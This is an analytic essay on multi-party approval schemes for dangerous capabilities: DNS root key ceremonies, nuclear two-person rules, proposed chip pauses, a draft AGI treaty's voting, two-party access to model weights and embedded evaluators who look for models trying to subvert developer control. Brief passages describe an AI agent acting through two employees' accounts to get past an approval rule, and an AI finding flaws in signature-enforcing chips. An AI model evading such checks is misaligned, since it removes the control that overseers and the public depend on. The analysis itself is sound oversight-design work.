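Suppose one official holds the key to a dangerous capability, and attackers have a 5 percent chance each year of compromising her through theft, bribery or threats. If the regime instead has five such holders, whose compromises are independent, and requires three of them to act, attackers need at least three. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

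or about 0.12 percent a year. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five holders fall.

Suppose that a fifth of each holder's compromises come from a cause that compromises all five (β = 0.2). The shared cause contributes 0.2 × 5 percent = 1 percent, and the separate causes add about 0.06 percent, for a total of about 1.1 percent. That is nine times the risk if the holders failed independently, but still about a fifth of the risk with one holder.

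Holders also fall ill, lose their cards and refuse to cooperate. The last column below assumes each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of being unavailable on the day the regime needs an approval.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Capture in a year, if independent | Capture in a year, if β = 0.2 | Too few holders available on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 19% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
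| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 41% |

With independent holders, each extra required approval cuts the risk of capture by a factor of 10 to 100. With β = 0.2, requiring more than three approvals barely reduces that risk and makes deadlock far more likely. An attacker can also cause a deadlock deliberately. Blocking a decision takes n − k + 1 holders, so two are enough under a four-of-five rule.

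Designers must therefore choose what happens when approval is missing. If the regime stops, a lost card or a bribed holder can halt work that people depend on. If it continues, an attacker can bypass the check by keeping the holders from meeting. Designers can set different thresholds for different actions, for example two of five holders to suspend a model and four of five to release it. With independent holders, compromised officials could then force a needless suspension in about 2.3 percent of years and a dangerous release in 0.003 percent. With β = 0.2, the chance of a dangerous release would be 1 percent.

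### The root key ceremonies

The internet's domain name system translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures protect it against forgery, and trust in all the signing keys depends on one key at the top, which signs for the "root zone". ICANN, a California nonprofit, keeps copies of this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year it holds a filmed ceremony at which staff and volunteers use the key to approve the working keys for the next three months.

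Each site has seven volunteers from around the world, called crypto officers. Each officer holds the physical key to a deposit box containing a smart card, and the device needs cards from at least three boxes. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups, and five of them must cooperate to use it. ICANN's staff control the buildings and the safes, so the officers cannot act without the staff.

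The known problems have been deadlocks. In February 2020 a safe at the California site would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony by a few days. The delay did no harm because the previous ceremony had approved the working keys well in advance. Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers at home. Several mailed their box keys to ICANN's staff in tamper-evident bags and watched the ceremony by video, and the staff approved nine months of working keys instead of three. The internet kept working, but for one day ICANN alone held everything it needed to use the key, and the main safeguard was that the officers could watch.

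The two sites also depended on the same device manufacturer. ICANN created a replacement root key in 2023, then shelved it because the manufacturer was leaving the business.

### Two officers and a coded lock

The American military does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. To launch a land-based Minuteman missile, two officers in an underground center must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach. A second center normally has to send the command as well. According to former launch officers, the missiles would also accept a command from one center if no other center canceled it within a set time, so that an enemy could not prevent a launch by destroying the other centers. Letting a launch proceed without a second center's approval increased the risk of an unauthorized launch.

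Coded locks divide authority between the people who have the weapon and the commanders who have the code. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft guarded by one American soldier. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe two years later. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later claimed that the air force kept the Minuteman launch code at eight zeros for years because commanders worried more about delay than misuse. The air force denies this.

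A better documented failure occurred in August 2007, when airmen at a base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, whose crew flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have inspected the missiles, but they skipped the checks or did them carelessly, and about a day and a half passed before anyone noticed the mistake. The checks were formally separate, but the people doing them had the same habits and relied on each other.

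The two officers also share a chain of command. Their job is to check that an order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise. The American president can order a launch without anyone else's approval. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The air force took him off missile duty and later discharged him.

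### Buterin's hardware pause

Buterin would accept an emergency cut in computing power if he saw the need, enforced through a threshold scheme that requires every party's consent. Industrial AI chips would contain a trusted component that lets them run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all sign each week. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so the bodies could not favor one owner. Buterin thinks a shutdown that relies on law alone would be more likely to acquire exemptions, for instance for armed forces.

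The chips stop unless all three bodies sign each week, so any one body could halt most of the world's AI computing. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in 1 percent of weeks because of a strike, a computer fault or a quarrel. The chance of at least one accidental halt in a year is then 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or 79 percent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut that chance to 1.5 percent, but a deliberate pause would then need two bodies to agree. A grace period of a few weeks would also prevent most accidental halts, but it would delay a deliberate pause.

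Someone who captured all three bodies would gain little directly, because they could only keep the chips running as they do today. Capturing one body would be enough to threaten a halt. That threat would be most useful to someone who owns computers the scheme doesn't cover, such as consumer hardware. The bodies' signatures would probably rely on the same mathematics, so someone who broke it could forge them all without corrupting anyone.

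### The votes in a draft treaty

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, Will MacAskill drafts a treaty for a joint AGI project. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential for making chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Member countries would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. MacAskill calls the specifics almost certainly wrong and has grown more hesitant about the idea since writing the draft.

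Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. The treaty would reserve 10 percent for all countries in good standing, and further members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Major decisions, including choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty, would need two thirds of the vote. The United States and the other founders together would have 67 percent, which is just enough. If one founder with an average share refused, the rest would have about 65 percent and would need votes from non-founders.

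This check depends on how officials count the shares. Companies may buy equity but get no votes, and members would buy theirs in stages. If only shares with votes count, and the 23 percent is unsold or belongs to companies, the United States has 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to make major decisions alone. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founding members must also agree, so the United States would need at least five others. The draft text of the treaty omits that rule, so the United States might not need any other member's agreement.

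The plan also splits the encrypted weights among the founders, for example by Shamir's method, and gives each founding country's leaders access to kill switches in the data centers. If each of the nine countries had an independent 1 percent chance a year of using a switch wrongly, wrongful shutdowns would occur in about 8.6 percent of years. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. He thinks it might prefer a variant suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would limit the damage a reckless member could do, but it would also make it harder for one honest member to stop the others.

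### Two approvals at a laboratory

AI companies already use small thresholds. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, the new controls included two-party authorization for access to model weights, which means an employee needs a colleague's approval. Suppose 100 employees have access, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance a year of trying to steal the weights. The chance of a theft that year is 9.5 percent if one thief is enough, and under 0.5 percent if two must conspire.

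That gain disappears if colleagues approve requests without looking. If they approve nine requests in ten this way, a lone thief still succeeds in about 8.6 percent of years. An attacker who controls the software that records approvals, or an AI agent that can act through two employees' accounts, doesn't need to corrupt anyone. The requester and the approver also answer to the same managers, so the rule protects the company from its staff much better than it protects the public from the company.

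### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators could provide a check that the company's managers do not control. In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic has given six people from METR, a nonprofit, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. METR's staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

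In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. The terms are stricter than at Anthropic. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. Von Arx also objects that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who is not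 on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for such work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's promise.

METR's two November reports suggest what outsiders can add. Anthropic had shared confidential data with METR for a study separate from the embedded program. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company that checks only its own work is less likely to publish a disagreement like that. METR states its main conclusions freely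 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on the judgment of a single outside organization.

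None of these evaluators can refuse an approval. The company still decides alone, and the evaluators are witnesses who may raise an alarm. Witnesses can matter a great deal, as the State Department did when it noticed that hackers were reading its email on Microsoft's servers. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A law could turn evaluators into key holders, such as by requiring two of three to approve a large training run. Governments would then face the risk of deadlock shown in the table, and evaluators would attract bribes and threats that witnesses are less likely to face.

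Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. The companies choose them, and according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, though Anthropic disputed part of this account. Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it runs a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Either way, the firings may lead other employees to say less to evaluators.

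METR works at both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both at once. The Indian Express reports that negotiators had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The companies wanted this to protect trade secrets, but it could also make the checks at different companies less alike.

### What still ties the parties together

The number of holders matters less than the number of things an attacker must defeat to reach k of them. Suppose five people hold shares under a three-of-five rule, and each of three governments has an independent 2 percent chance a year of forcing all the holders on its territory to obey. If three holders live in one country, that government can reach the threshold alone, and the annual risk is 2 percent. If one of those three moves so that the holders are spread two, two and one, at least two governments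 must coerce their holders to reach the threshold, and the risk falls about seventeenfold, to about 0.12 percent.

Where a scheme keeps its equipment also matters. The root key's officers come from many countries, but both sites where they can use it are in the United States, where one government could seize the devices. Half of the data centers in MacAskill's plan would also be in the United States. The plan's other founding countries are American allies, and several depend on the United States for their defense. If the United States pressed them all at once, they might all vote the same way, even though each government decides separately.

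Legal independence doesn't help much if all the holders approve actions through one program. A flaw in that program could let an attacker forge every approval. Using different programs would reduce that risk, unless their developers made the same mistakes. The holders may also ask AI models whether a request is safe. If they all use the same model, or models with similar errors, the same misleading answer can lead several holders to approve an unsafe request.

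An emergency can also affect every holder at the same time. Even if no attacker has compromised them, officials in every allied country might agree during a war to suspend the rule that requires their consent, because each fears that a delay would help the enemy.

Designers could look for such weaknesses by listing every government, employer, program, supplier and plausible emergency, and counting how many holders each reaches. Anything that reaches k holders can defeat the scheme, and anything that reaches n − k + 1 can paralyze it. The list would miss causes nobody had thought of, so a sensible estimate of β would still be above zero.

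### Rules and rivals

Hadshar and Davidson doubted that rules could restrain a single project as reliably as competition restrains a company. A voting threshold is also a rule, and the people it restrains could become strong enough to change it. In MacAskill's draft, for example, the two-thirds vote that restrains the project can also amend the treaty.

The best reply is that designers can tie some rules to things that the project needs and other parties control. In MacAskill's plan, the founding members include countries that make essential chips and chipmaking machines. If the United States ignored their votes, those countries could stop deliveries, which would hurt the project much as losing customers hurts a company. Chips that run only with foreign signatures would have a similar effect. Competition isn't guaranteed to last either. Rivals can merge, a government can take them over, and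 in Buterin's example of AI that speeds up its own improvement, a small lead becomes a large one.

This reply is strong only while the project needs its partners. A project whose AI could design and manufacture chips would not need foreign suppliers, and it might find flaws in the components that enforce the signatures. Splitting the key to one model's weights also gives the partners no control over a successor that the project trains in secret. The threshold would therefore have to cover the computing power used for training as well as each finished model. MacAskill's draft allows up to five years after AGI to settle the permanent rules, by which time a project that had automated chipmaking might no longer need its partners.
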